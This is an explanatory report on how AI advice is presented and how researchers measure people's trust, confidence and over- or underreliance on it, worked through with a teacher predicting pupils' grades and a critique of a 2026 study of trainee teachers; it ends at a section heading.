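# Trust, confidence and overreliance in AI-assisted decisions: the effects of how advice is presented and how often it agrees with the user

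## What do trust, confidence and consistency mean in AI-assisted decisions?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) lists clinical diagnosis, finance, court decisions and forecasting among the fields for which such systems exist. Psychologists and computer scientists study what people do with the advice and whether their decisions improve. Much of this work concerns when the advice appears and how often the person and the AI reach the same answer. The vocabulary can be confusing because different studies use "trust", "confidence" and "consistency" to mean different things.

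The example used throughout is a teacher predicting a pupil's final grade. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, gave this task to trainee teachers, who saw eight facts about each pupil: the mother's and the father's education, whether the pupil hoped to go on to higher education, weekly study time, absences, past class failures, and the grades for the first and second terms. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Suppose grades run from 0 to 20, the teacher estimates 12, and the AI predicts 10. Nobody will know the true grade until the end of the year.

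### Four ways of presenting the advice

In concurrent (one-step) presentation, the teacher opens the pupil's record and sees the AI's 10 beside the eight facts. She considers as much of each as she wants and enters one number. The system stores only that number, so there is no record of what she would have entered alone.

In sequential, or two-step, presentation, the teacher first sees only the facts and enters her initial judgement, 12. She then sees the AI's 10 and enters her final decision, which may be 12, 10 or somewhere between. Researchers often collect more than the initial judgement at the first step. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants chose one of two answers and set their confidence on a slider before seeing the AI's suggestion. The slider ran from 50% to 100%, since anyone less than 50% confident in one answer should pick the other. *The Response Shift Paradigm to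 Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) describes a grade-prediction task similar to the teacher's. Before seeing the AI's number, participants gave a confidence range for their grade and marked which of the pupil's features they had used.

When advice comes on request, the teacher reads the facts and can press a button to see the AI's prediction. If she never presses it, she decides alone. To use the button well, she has to judge whether the AI is likely to do better than she would on this pupil. Steyvers and Kumar treat this presentation as a variation of the sequential one because it encourages people to form a view before they see any advice. However, the teacher's first opinion is not recorded unless the system requires her to enter it before she can press the button.

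The last presentation shows advice only when the AI disagrees with the user. The teacher enters 12, and the system compares this with the AI's prediction of 10, which she hasn't seen. Because the numbers differ, the system shows her the advice and she may revise her prediction. If she had entered 10, she would have gone straight on to the next pupil. For grades, the designer has to decide how large a gap counts as disagreement, perhaps one point or three. A teacher who knows the rule can also infer from the absence of advice that the AI's prediction was close to hers, so she still receives some advice.

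Steyvers and Kumar also discuss time-delayed advice, where the AI's answer arrives after a pause that gives the person time to think. Experiments have found conflicting results on whether the order changes the quality of decisions.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-used review, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, such as reliance, if circumstances allow. The teacher may believe that the AI predicted last year's grades well, trust it for that reason, intend to use its prediction, and then enter 10. In this report, trust means a person's reported willingness to depend on the AI, which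 researchers usually measure with a questionnaire rating. Reliance means behaviour in which the advice changes or determines the final decision.

Trust and reliance can easily occur without each other. A teacher who thinks the AI is worthless may work out 10 from the term grades and then see that the AI also gives 10. She agrees with it, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it. Another teacher distrusts the AI but relies on it anyway, copying its numbers because she has thirty reports to finish by the evening. A third trusts the AI but keeps her own 12 because she knows that the pupil has just recovered from a long illness, which none of the eight facts would show. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on.

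Some evidence suggests that people's reported trust in an AI is only loosely related to how often they accept its suggestions. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with a simulated AI giving its prediction. Trust scores from a questionnaire at the end correlated with the rate of accepting the AI's suggestions at only r = 0.25, which is about 6% of shared variation. The task was hypothetical and the answers had no consequences, so the correlation may be different in a real school, but it is low enough that a trust rating cannot replace a record of what people did.

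Studies nevertheless use "trust" for both opinions and behaviour. Wang and colleagues define trust as the extent to which participants rely on the AI's suggestions, which is behaviour, but measure it by asking for a rating from 1 to 7 after each prediction. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) uses "trust" to mean how often people switched to the AI's prediction or handed the decision over to it. Comparing trust across the two papers therefore means comparing participants' opinions with their actions.

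### Whose confidence, and in what?

Self-confidence is how sure a person is that their own answer is right. AI confidence is the probability the AI displays that its advice is right, such as "80%" next to the predicted 10. Trust is different from both. A teacher who has taught the pupil for two years may be very sure of her 12 and still have high trust in the AI, while a newcomer may doubt both her own answer and the AI's. If the AI displays 95% but the teacher does not believe the figure, AI confidence is high and trust is low.

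Neither kind of confidence guarantees a right answer. People can be certain and still be wrong. An AI that displays accurate probabilities will still be wrong about one in five of the pupils for whom it shows 80%, and many systems display inaccurate probabilities.

What a self-confidence rating measures depends on when people are asked for it. In the advisor condition of *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants rated their confidence twice for each task. The researchers took the first rating as confidence in the person's own decision and the second as confidence in the joint decision of person and AI. The teacher who was unsure of her 12 may become quite sure of a final 10 because the AI supplied it, so her second rating partly reflects her view of the AI. Wang and colleagues asked only about confidence in the final decision, so the ratings from both of their groups are of the second kind.

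### Right and wrong advice

Overreliance and underreliance, unlike everything discussed so far, depend on the pupil's actual grade. If the teacher accepted the AI's prediction of 10 and the pupil finishes with 12, the teacher overrelied, because she accepted wrong advice. If she kept her own prediction of 12 and the pupil finishes with 10, she underrelied, because she rejected correct advice. If the final grade is 13, both predictions are wrong but hers is closer, so studies of grades often measure how far a prediction is from the actual grade, as Wang and colleagues did.

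These labels depend on the outcome, which the teacher doesn't know when she decides. She can aim for calibrated reliance, which means following the advice only when it is more likely to be right than her own judgement. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's grade of 10 is right and *q* the probability that her grade of 12 is right. Switching changes her chance of being right by *p* − *q*, so she should switch when *p* is larger than *q*. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, since the true grade may be neither 10 nor 12.

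A teacher can meet this standard and still overrely on the AI for particular pupils. Say the AI is right about eight in ten pupils of a certain kind and the teacher about five in ten, and she can't tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. Following the AI is the better policy, but it will lead her to accept wrong advice for two pupils in ten. Another teacher, who copies a poor system's prediction that happens to be right, has accepted no wrong advice, but her reliance was badly calibrated. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use a wider definition, on which people overrely when they depend on a system beyond its warranted capabilities, whether by accepting wrong outputs or by delegating what they should not. Under that definition, this second teacher could count as overrelying too. This report uses the narrower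 meaning, accepting wrong advice, because experimenters can count how often it happens.

Overtrust, as Lee and See use the term, is an attitude of trust that exceeds what the system can do. A teacher who believes that the AI never errs overtrusts it even in a week when all its predictions are correct. Underreliance does not require low trust. The teacher who kept her 12 because of the pupil's illness may find in June that the AI's 10 was right.

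### Two meanings of consistency

"Decision consistency" between a person and an AI can mean either an initial match or final agreement. In an initial match, the person's initial judgement is the same as the AI's advice. In final agreement, the person's final decision is the same as the advice, whatever the reason. Four possible records for one pupil show the difference.

| Initial judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Initial match | Final agreement |
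|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | no | yes |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | no | no |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | no | no |

Concurrent presentation removes the first column. The first two rows then look the same, a 10 next to a 10, although the advice left the teacher's number unchanged in the first and moved it by two points in the second. In the last row, nobody can tell whether the teacher kept an earlier view or formed her 12 in reaction to the AI's 10. Sequential presentation keeps all the columns, which is why Spillner and colleagues conclude that only a two-step design can measure whether people change their minds. Even then, the advice may have had an effect in the first row, by making the teacher surer of her 10 or stopping her from having second thoughts.

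The other two presentations provide only part of this information. Advice after disagreement requires an initial judgement, so the system can record every initial match. But people never see advice that matches their own answer, so their response to it can't be observed. Advice on request allows both comparisons only if the system asks for an answer first, and only for the pupils the teacher chose to ask about.

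A result about "consistency" can therefore mean different things. Trust in a piece of advice cannot have caused an initial match, because the user makes the initial judgement before seeing the advice, but it can cause final agreement, because people who trust the advice adopt it. Wang and colleagues do not specify which they counted. Their concurrent group gave no initial judgement, so they can only have counted final agreement there, but they could have counted either for the sequential group.

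### Advice from people and from machines

The sequential arrangement predates its use with AI. Psychologists call it the judge–advisor system, a name associated with Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One person, the advisor, gives an opinion to another, the judge, who alone decides. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020. In the typical experiment it describes, participants answer a quantitative question, see the opinion of an anonymous peer, and give a revised estimate. The teacher's task follows the same steps, with a random forest in place of the peer.

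Research on human advice is an imperfect guide to AI advice. In most of these experiments, participants could not choose whether to receive advice, and only 29% of the articles dealt with how people come to seek or offer it, while 69% dealt with how they use it. There is therefore less research on requested advice than on sequential advice. Steyvers and Kumar also report that people tend to discount the advice of others because they cannot see the reasoning behind it, and suggest that an AI's reasoning may be even harder to interpret. An AI also brings no friendship or empathy to the exchange, and it can attach a probability to every answer.

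A second line of research began with machines that people supervise. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Researchers in this field call the first two cases misuse and the third disuse, which Ibrahim and colleagues equate with overreliance and underreliance.

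Automation bias, a term from the same field, is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking and search for information. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The teacher who enters the AI's predicted grade of 10 without looking at the term grades risks an error of commission. If the advice appears only when the AI disagrees with her, she risks something like an error of omission, since she may take a blank screen as proof that her grade is right. Automation bias is a proposed cause of overreliance, which is an act, so either can occur without the other. For example, a teacher who studies all eight facts, weighs them against the prediction and still accepts a wrong 10 has overrelied without showing automation bias.

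### Why more trust is not the aim

More trust in AI advice is not always better, because the advice is sometimes wrong. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%), while the participants who answered before seeing the advice were right 67% of the time. Accepting every suggestion would have gained someone about six percentage points over that average, but would also have meant accepting all four errors. A person who ignored the advice would not have been misled, but would have missed the gain. The participants' final accuracy was 73%, no better than the AI's alone.

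Raising everybody's trust would at most have moved people towards accepting every suggestion. To do better than 73%, they needed to accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones, and a general increase in trust doesn't help people tell them apart. Higher resolution does. Lee and See use this term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of capability in the system. A teacher who rates the AI 5 out of 7 for every pupil may be about right on average, but her trust won't help her spot that the AI may be wrong about the pupil with the long illness.

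Steyvers and Kumar use the term complementarity for the case in which a person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. They distinguish two reasons it may not occur. People may choose badly between their own answer and the AI's, or there may be little to gain because one is much more accurate than the other and the two tend to err on the same cases. For example, if a teacher and an AI both give a pupil the wrong grade, choosing between their grades cannot produce the right one.

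## How can reliance on an AI be told apart from agreeing with it?

A person's final decision can match the AI's advice even if they didn't rely on it, as with the teacher who worked out 10 for herself. The common measures of reliance differ mainly in how they treat cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

### A hundred pupils

Suppose the teacher predicts only whether each of 100 pupils will pass or fail. On her own she is right about 70 of them, and the AI is right about 80. Suppose their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong about a pupil whether the AI is right or wrong. Both are then right about 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 pupils. Only the teacher is right about 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14, only the AI about 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, and neither about the remaining 6. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so their initial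 predictions match for 56 + 6 = 62 pupils and differ for 38.

The teacher now sees the AI's advice. She keeps her answer wherever the two match. Where they disagree, the AI is right about 24 pupils and wrong about 14. She switches to its answer for 18 of the 24 and 5 of the 14.

| Who is right at first | Pupils | Switches to the AI's answer | Final decision agrees with the AI | Final decision is right |
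|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | – | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the teacher | 14 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Neither | 6 | – | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 85 | 83 |

The final agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. Here it is 85 out of 100, or 85%. It is easy to calculate because it doesn't require an initial judgement. But the teacher already agreed with the AI on 62 of those 85 decisions before she saw its advice, so she would have scored 62% even if she had ignored it. A more accurate teacher, who judged 90 pupils correctly on her own, would score 74% while ignoring the advice.

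The switch rate leaves these cases out. It is the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements, here 23/38, or 61%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the two measures the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. It restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements because the other cases don't clearly show reliance. The switch rate still doesn't account for who was right. If the teacher had switched for all 14 pupils the AI was wrong about and for only 9 of the other 24, her switch rate would again be 23/38, but she would have been right about 65 pupils, fewer than without any advice.

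Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore divided the disagreements according to who was right and proposed two rates:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong initial judgements corrected by right advice ÷ all wrong initial judgements that met right advice. For the teacher this is 18/24, or 75%.
- Relative self-reliance = right initial judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all right initial judgements that met wrong advice. For the teacher this is 9/14, or 64%.

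Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both measures. The teacher's final accuracy is 83%, made up of the 56 pupils she and the AI were both right about, the 18 answers she corrected, and the 9 right answers she kept when the AI was wrong.

Neither rate means much without the other, because a person who copies every suggestion has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice. Each person worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers picked the patients so that each model diagnosed 30 of 60 correctly. Relative AI reliance averaged 55% and relative self-reliance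 58% with the balanced model, compared with 12% and 75% with the dengue-heavy model. People rejected nearly all of the dengue-heavy model's useful corrections, although self-reliance alone would suggest that they coped better with it.

Comparing the two rates also shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. The teacher switched in 75% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 36% of those where it was wrong. If her switching had nothing to do with who was right, the two rates would be equal. If she had chosen her 23 switches at random from the disagreements, she would have been right about roughly 76 pupils, about seven fewer than she was.

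A single combined score can hide this. Because the AI in the example is right more often than the teacher, any increase in random switching raises her accuracy, up to the AI's own 80%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding explanations to the advice raised a combined rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations seem to have made people follow advice somewhat more often whether it was right or wrong, which is enough to improve the combined rate if most of the advice is right.

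### Advice on a scale

When the teacher predicts a grade instead of a pass or fail, she can move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final decision − initial judgement| ÷ |advice − initial judgement|

If a person first estimates 12, sees the AI's estimate of 10 and settles on 11, she has moved one of the two points toward the AI's answer, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if she keeps 12 and 1 if she adopts 10. With only two possible answers, every disagreement gives a weight of either 0 or 1, so the average is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which she switches to the AI's answer.

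The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. A teacher who moves one point, from 11 to the AI's 10, gets a weight of 1, while one who moves one point from 12 towards advice of 2 gets 0.1. The absolute values also discard direction. If a teacher starts at 12, is advised 10 and moves away to 13, the formula gives 0.5, the same as if she had moved to 11. Researchers who care about such reactions need to keep the signs, which give −0.5. An average of 0.5 may come from people who all compromised, or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it. The formula also leaves out the pupil's actual grade, so a high weight may be good or bad.

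### Three rates of overreliance

The AI is wrong about 20 of the 100 pupils, and the teacher ends with its wrong answer for 11 of them. She had already given that answer herself for 6 and switched to it for the other 5. If all agreement with wrong advice counts as overreliance, her rate is 11/20, or 55%. If only switches count, the rate is 5/14, or 36%, because she could switch to a wrong answer only for the 14 pupils she had first judged correctly.

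Researchers use both. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* counts a student as accepting incorrect advice whenever the final answer matches a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT, and treats this as the main sign of maladaptive reliance. The study separately records whether students revised their answers towards the advice, so it could have excluded those who had made the same mistake unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives a formula that counts only right answers changed to wrong ones but divides by all initial disagreements. For the teacher, that is 5/38, or 13%. Three papers could therefore report overreliance of 55%, 36% and 13% for the same behaviour.

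The disagreement is partly about what the word should mean. A headteacher who wants to know what share of the AI's errors the staff miss needs the 55% figure, because an uncaught error harms the pupil whoever made it first. Someone asking how often the AI led the teacher into an error needs the 36% figure, because the teacher would have been wrong about the other six pupils anyway (unless the AI's agreement stopped her from thinking again). Only the second question is about reliance. An overreliance rate based on all agreement will also rise if the person becomes worse at the task, even if the AI's influence stays the same.

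Raees and Papangelis sort the literature into three views, which classify these six pupils differently. On the traditional view, a person who ends with a wrong answer that the AI also gave has overrelied. The appropriateness view, which follows Schemmer and colleagues, leaves this case out. The dominance view classifies cases by whether the technology's influence improved or damaged the decision, and this one counts as "detrimental reliance". When a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, the dominance view's term is "beneficial over-reliance", although the same correction raises a person's score for relative AI reliance.

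An experimenter can make the AI always disagree with the participant's initial answer, so that agreement isn't mistaken for reliance. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI then recommended the other one. Every trial showed whether the participant would switch. But the more accurate a participant was, the less accurate the AI's advice was. Someone who was right 70% of the time received advice that was right 30% of the time. According to the paper, this design can't establish whether people adjust their reliance to an AI's accuracy.

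### Estimating a judgement nobody recorded

If the teacher records no initial judgement, as in concurrent presentation, a researcher can still count how often the teacher's final answer agreed with the AI's. It did so for 74 of the 80 pupils the AI was right about and 11 of the 20 it was wrong about. These counts give the final agreement rate, the final accuracy and overreliance measured as the share of wrong advice the teacher agreed with (55%). The switch rate and both relative rates can't be calculated without an initial judgement.

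Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated the judgements people would have made without advice, using other cases that the same people decided without it. Sixty people sorted images of everyday objects, blurred by varying amounts of noise, into 16 categories. In each of four blocks, they classified 48 images with the AI's suggestions on the screen and 16 without. The researchers then fitted a two-part statistical model.

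The first part uses the unassisted answers to estimate how able each person is and how difficult each image is. From these it calculates θ, the probability that a particular person would have classified a particular image correctly alone. The second part describes what happens when advice is present. The model assumes that a person whose own answer matches the AI's keeps it, and that otherwise the person switches with probability α. When the AI is right, there are two ways to finish with the right answer, by having it already or by switching to it, so

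probability of a right final decision = θ + (1 − θ)α.

The teacher's hidden switches can be estimated with this method. Suppose she judges a separate set of pupils without advice and is right about 70% of them, so θ is 0.7. With advice, she is right about 74 of the 80 pupils for whom the AI is right, or 0.925. Solving 0.925 = 0.7 + 0.3α gives α = 0.75, which matches the 18/24 that could be observed directly only with a record of her initial judgements. When the AI is wrong, she agrees with it 55% of the time, either because she made the same error or because she switched. Solving 0.55 = 0.3 + 0.7α gives an α of about 0.36, or 5/14.

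People can't see whether advice is right, so in the full model α depends on what they can see or feel: their own confidence (three levels), the AI's displayed confidence (four levels), and which of three AIs of different accuracy they were working with. The researchers tested the estimates in a sequential experiment with 75 people, in which the switches were visible. The estimated and observed patterns had the same shape, with some differences in size. In both, people took advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall.

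This is good evidence that the method can recover the average pattern of reliance in a simple task. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since no participant's estimated switches were checked against their real ones. The model also assumes that the final answer is always either the person's own or the AI's, and that people's unassisted performance shows what they would have answered on the assisted trials. Most importantly, the method needs some decisions made without advice, so a study that shows the AI's answer on every case cannot use it.

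### The best possible use of both answers

Tejeda and colleagues then compared people's switching with every policy they could have adopted, and the average policies ranked in or near the top 10%. The participants had the advantage of familiar objects and of seeing the right answer after every trial. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base their measure of reliance on this kind of comparison. They were dissatisfied with the usual definitions, which can give contradictory diagnoses. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet researchers looking at individual cases often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice.

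Their framework defines the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that the two answers differ, which is the switch rate. It then compares the person's score, *B*, with three others:

- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In the example it is the AI's 80.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
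- The constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach with the same switch rate as the real person.

The gap between the baseline and *R*, called Δ, is the most anyone could gain by combining the two answers. Reliance loss, (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ, is the share of this gain that the person loses by switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ, is the share they lose by switching in the wrong cases.

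A perfect judge who could always tell whether the teacher or the AI was right would be wrong only about the 6 pupils whom both got wrong, so *R* is 94 and Δ is 14. With only 23 switches, the judge would miss one correction and score 93. The teacher scored 83, so her reliance loss is 1/14 and her discrimination loss is 10/14. She switched almost as often as she should have, but often for the wrong pupils.

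The diagnosis depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker could have known. Suppose instead that the pupils' records separate the 38 disagreements into only two groups. For 20 pupils with many absences the AI is right 17 times, and for the other 18 the teacher is right 11 times. Following the AI for the first group and the teacher for the second is the best policy, and it gets 56 + 17 + 11 = 84 pupils right. If the teacher's 23 switches covered all 20 pupils with many absences and 3 others, she gained three of the four points available over always following the AI. Her final accuracy is still 83%, but it is now close to the best anyone could have done.

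Real cases, such as whole documents, rarely fall into two clear groups, so Guo and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark. The upper bound, like the 94 above, assumes that the outcome of each recorded case is knowable. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and find the better choice for each group. The main analyses use the upper bound, which can count unforeseeable errors as failures of discrimination, although the researchers report that the grouped version confirmed their conclusions.

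They applied the framework to published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to overrely on the AI. The reanalysis showed that people did switch to the AI's answer more often than was ideal, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker choosing between their answers and the AI's would have done almost no better than the AI alone.

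### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments, published up to 2025, that measured whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported the final agreement rate and eight the switch rate. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts probably overstate how carefully the wider field measures reliance.

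Twenty of the 22 studies used sequential presentation, at least in part, and four used concurrent presentation. Most of the measures need an initial judgement, which explains the preference for sequential presentation, but as a result researchers know most about reliance in an arrangement that many working systems don't use. Twenty studies had lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven simulated the AI. Almost all the tasks had a fixed right answer, which is needed to calculate any rate that depends on correctness.

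Twenty studies also collected self-reports, such as ratings of confidence or trust. These can correlate with behaviour more strongly than the trust ratings of Spillner and colleagues did (r = 0.25). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between self-reported reliance and following advice was 0.425, which still leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained.

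Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on a standard set of measures and recommend that the field adopt one. Even without one, studies of two-choice tasks could publish the number of cases in each of eight combinations, since the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Readers could then calculate every rate in the teacher's example, whichever definition of overreliance the study used.

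## What did the study of trainee teachers test and find?

Wang and colleagues published their study in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference. They asked whether trainee teachers' errors, trust and confidence depend on when the AI's prediction appears and whether it agrees with their own. They randomised the timing but could not control whether the predictions agreed, so the study is better evidence about timing than about agreement.

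### The task

Sixty education students at a Chinese teacher-training university took part, with 30 randomly assigned to concurrent presentation and 30 to sequential presentation. The analysis excluded one person in the concurrent group who gave incomplete responses. After a short tutorial, two attention checks and two practice trials, each participant predicted the final grades of 25 pupils, for a total of 1,475 predictions. The AI was equally accurate for both groups. Participants didn't learn any pupil's actual grade during the main task, so they could judge the AI only by how plausible its predictions looked.

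After each pupil, participants rated their trust in the AI's prediction and their confidence in their own final decision, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The study measured performance by absolute error, the distance in points between the final decision and the actual grade.

The records describe real pupils and come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014), a public dataset on two Portuguese secondary schools. Wang's team picked the eight facts out of 33 attributes because they correlated strongly with the final grade. Two of them, the first-term and second-term grades, provide most of the predictive power. Cortez and Silva introduced the data in *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance*, where they compared several models with the simple rule of using the second-term grade as the prediction. They measured root mean squared error, a measure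 of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | Mathematics | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the second-term grade | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Random forest with both term grades | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| Random forest without either term grade | 3.90 | 2.67 |

In Portuguese, the random forest did no better than the simple rule. Wang and colleagues do not report which subject they used or how accurate their own random forest was. If they used Portuguese, the AI's advice may have added little for a participant who noticed that final grades tend to follow second-term grades. The participants knew only the eight facts about each pupil, so they could not correct the AI using the private knowledge a real teacher has, such as a pupil's recent illness.

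### Average errors and ratings

Standard deviations are in brackets after the averages below. "Agreed" and "disagreed" describe whether the person's decision matched the AI's, which the paper calls consistency and inconsistency.

| Presentation | Person and AI | Error (points) | Trust (1–7) | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | Agreed | 0.80 (0.67) | 6.04 (0.81) | 5.93 (0.80) |
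| Concurrent | Disagreed | 0.99 (0.86) | 4.41 (1.30) | 5.94 (0.77) |
| Sequential | Agreed | 0.80 (0.71) | 5.89 (0.91) | 5.68 (0.99) |
| Sequential | Disagreed | 0.82 (0.82) | 4.12 (1.00) | 5.26 (0.89) |

The largest differences were in trust, which was lower after disagreement by 1.63 points in the concurrent group and 1.77 in the sequential group, though it stayed slightly above the midpoint of 4. Errors were small in all four rows. If the standard deviations describe individual predictions, the root mean squared errors were about 1.0 to 1.3, no worse than Cortez and Silva got by using the second-term Portuguese grade as the prediction. However, Wang and colleagues removed outliers, leaving only errors from 0 to 4, and they don't report what rule they used or how many they removed. If a participant followed a prediction that was six points off, the results would omit that case, even though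 it would be one of the most serious examples of overreliance.

The paper doesn't report how often each group agreed with the AI, so readers can only work out a range for each group's overall averages. Whatever those rates were, average confidence must have been about 5.9 in the concurrent group and between 5.26 and 5.68 in the sequential group, a difference of about 0.25 to 0.7 points. The sequential group's overall error was between 0.19 points lower and 0.02 points higher than the concurrent group's. Trust depended so heavily on agreement that either group could have had the higher overall average.

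### What a cumulative link mixed model estimates

Wang and colleagues analysed the ratings, which ran from 1 to 7, with a cumulative link mixed model, which uses only their order. Averaging them would assume that every step on the scale is the same size, but a teacher might move easily from 4 to 5 and save 7 for the few pupils she feels certain about.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains that the model assumes a person's confidence lies on a hidden, continuous scale, which six cutpoints divide into the seven ratings. A teacher whose confidence lies above the highest cutpoint answers 7, one just below it answers 6, and so on. A condition such as sequential presentation moves people up or down the scale while the cutpoints stay where they are. The software estimates the cutpoints and the size of the move together from the observed ratings. The model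 is "mixed" because it also gives each participant a personal starting level, called a random intercept, since some people give high ratings to everything. Wang's team also added a random intercept for each of the 25 rounds.

The estimates are distances on the hidden scale, so an estimate of −0.77 for confidence does not mean a drop of 0.77 rating points. The effect on ratings depends on the distribution the model assumes for hidden confidence. For a participant who would rate her confidence 7 for 30% of pupils, a move of −0.77 reduces this to about 10% under a normal distribution, or about 17% under a logistic distribution, the other common choice. The paper doesn't specify which one the analysis used.

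The team also used this model for the errors, treating errors of 0 to 4 points as five ordered categories. This is legitimate but less natural, because grade points, unlike ratings, come in equal steps. An estimate of 0.26 means that larger errors became somewhat more likely, not that errors grew by 0.26 of a grade point.

The standard form of the model also assumes that a condition shifts everyone's hidden score without changing the spread, and that the shift is the same at every cutpoint. Syiem and Velloso recommend testing these assumptions, which often fail, and reporting the result. Wang and colleagues report no such test. In the concurrent group, trust ratings varied more after disagreement (a standard deviation of 1.30, against 0.81), which could mean that the spread of hidden scores changed. The difference could also have arisen because ratings near 6 have little room above them.

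### What the model found

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals, the range in which the true value probably lies if the statistical model is right. The paper counts an effect as significant if its interval excludes zero.

| Outcome | Sequential presentation | Disagreement with the AI | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.13) | 0.26 (0.09 to 0.42) | −0.20 (−0.43 to 0.03) |
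| Trust | −0.38 (−0.89 to 0.11) | −2.40 (−2.60 to −2.19) | 0.10 (−0.14 to 0.34) |
| Confidence | −0.77 (−1.46 to −0.12) | −0.33 (−0.51 to −0.14) | −0.24 (−0.49 to 0.01) |

Presenting the AI's advice sequentially lowered confidence but had no clear effect on error or trust. Disagreement with the AI was associated with much lower trust, somewhat lower confidence and larger errors.

The way advice was presented had no clear effect, but it may still have a real one, especially on trust. The comparison between presentations is based on 59 people, who use rating scales quite differently, and its interval for trust runs from a considerable drop to a slight rise. The comparison between agreement and disagreement uses differences within each person's 25 trials, so its interval for trust is less than half as wide. Measuring each person's self-confidence before the main task could have made the first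 comparison more precise. *As Confidence Aligns* included a stage for this, in which participants worked before receiving any AI advice.

The interaction column concerns whether disagreement mattered more under one presentation than the other. All three intervals include zero, so the model doesn't establish that it did. But the intervals for error and confidence only just include zero and are almost entirely negative, so the evidence is weak both for and against an interaction. This matters because the path model that Wang's team fitted afterwards relies on agreement changing the effect of presentation on confidence.

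### Which comparison each estimate makes

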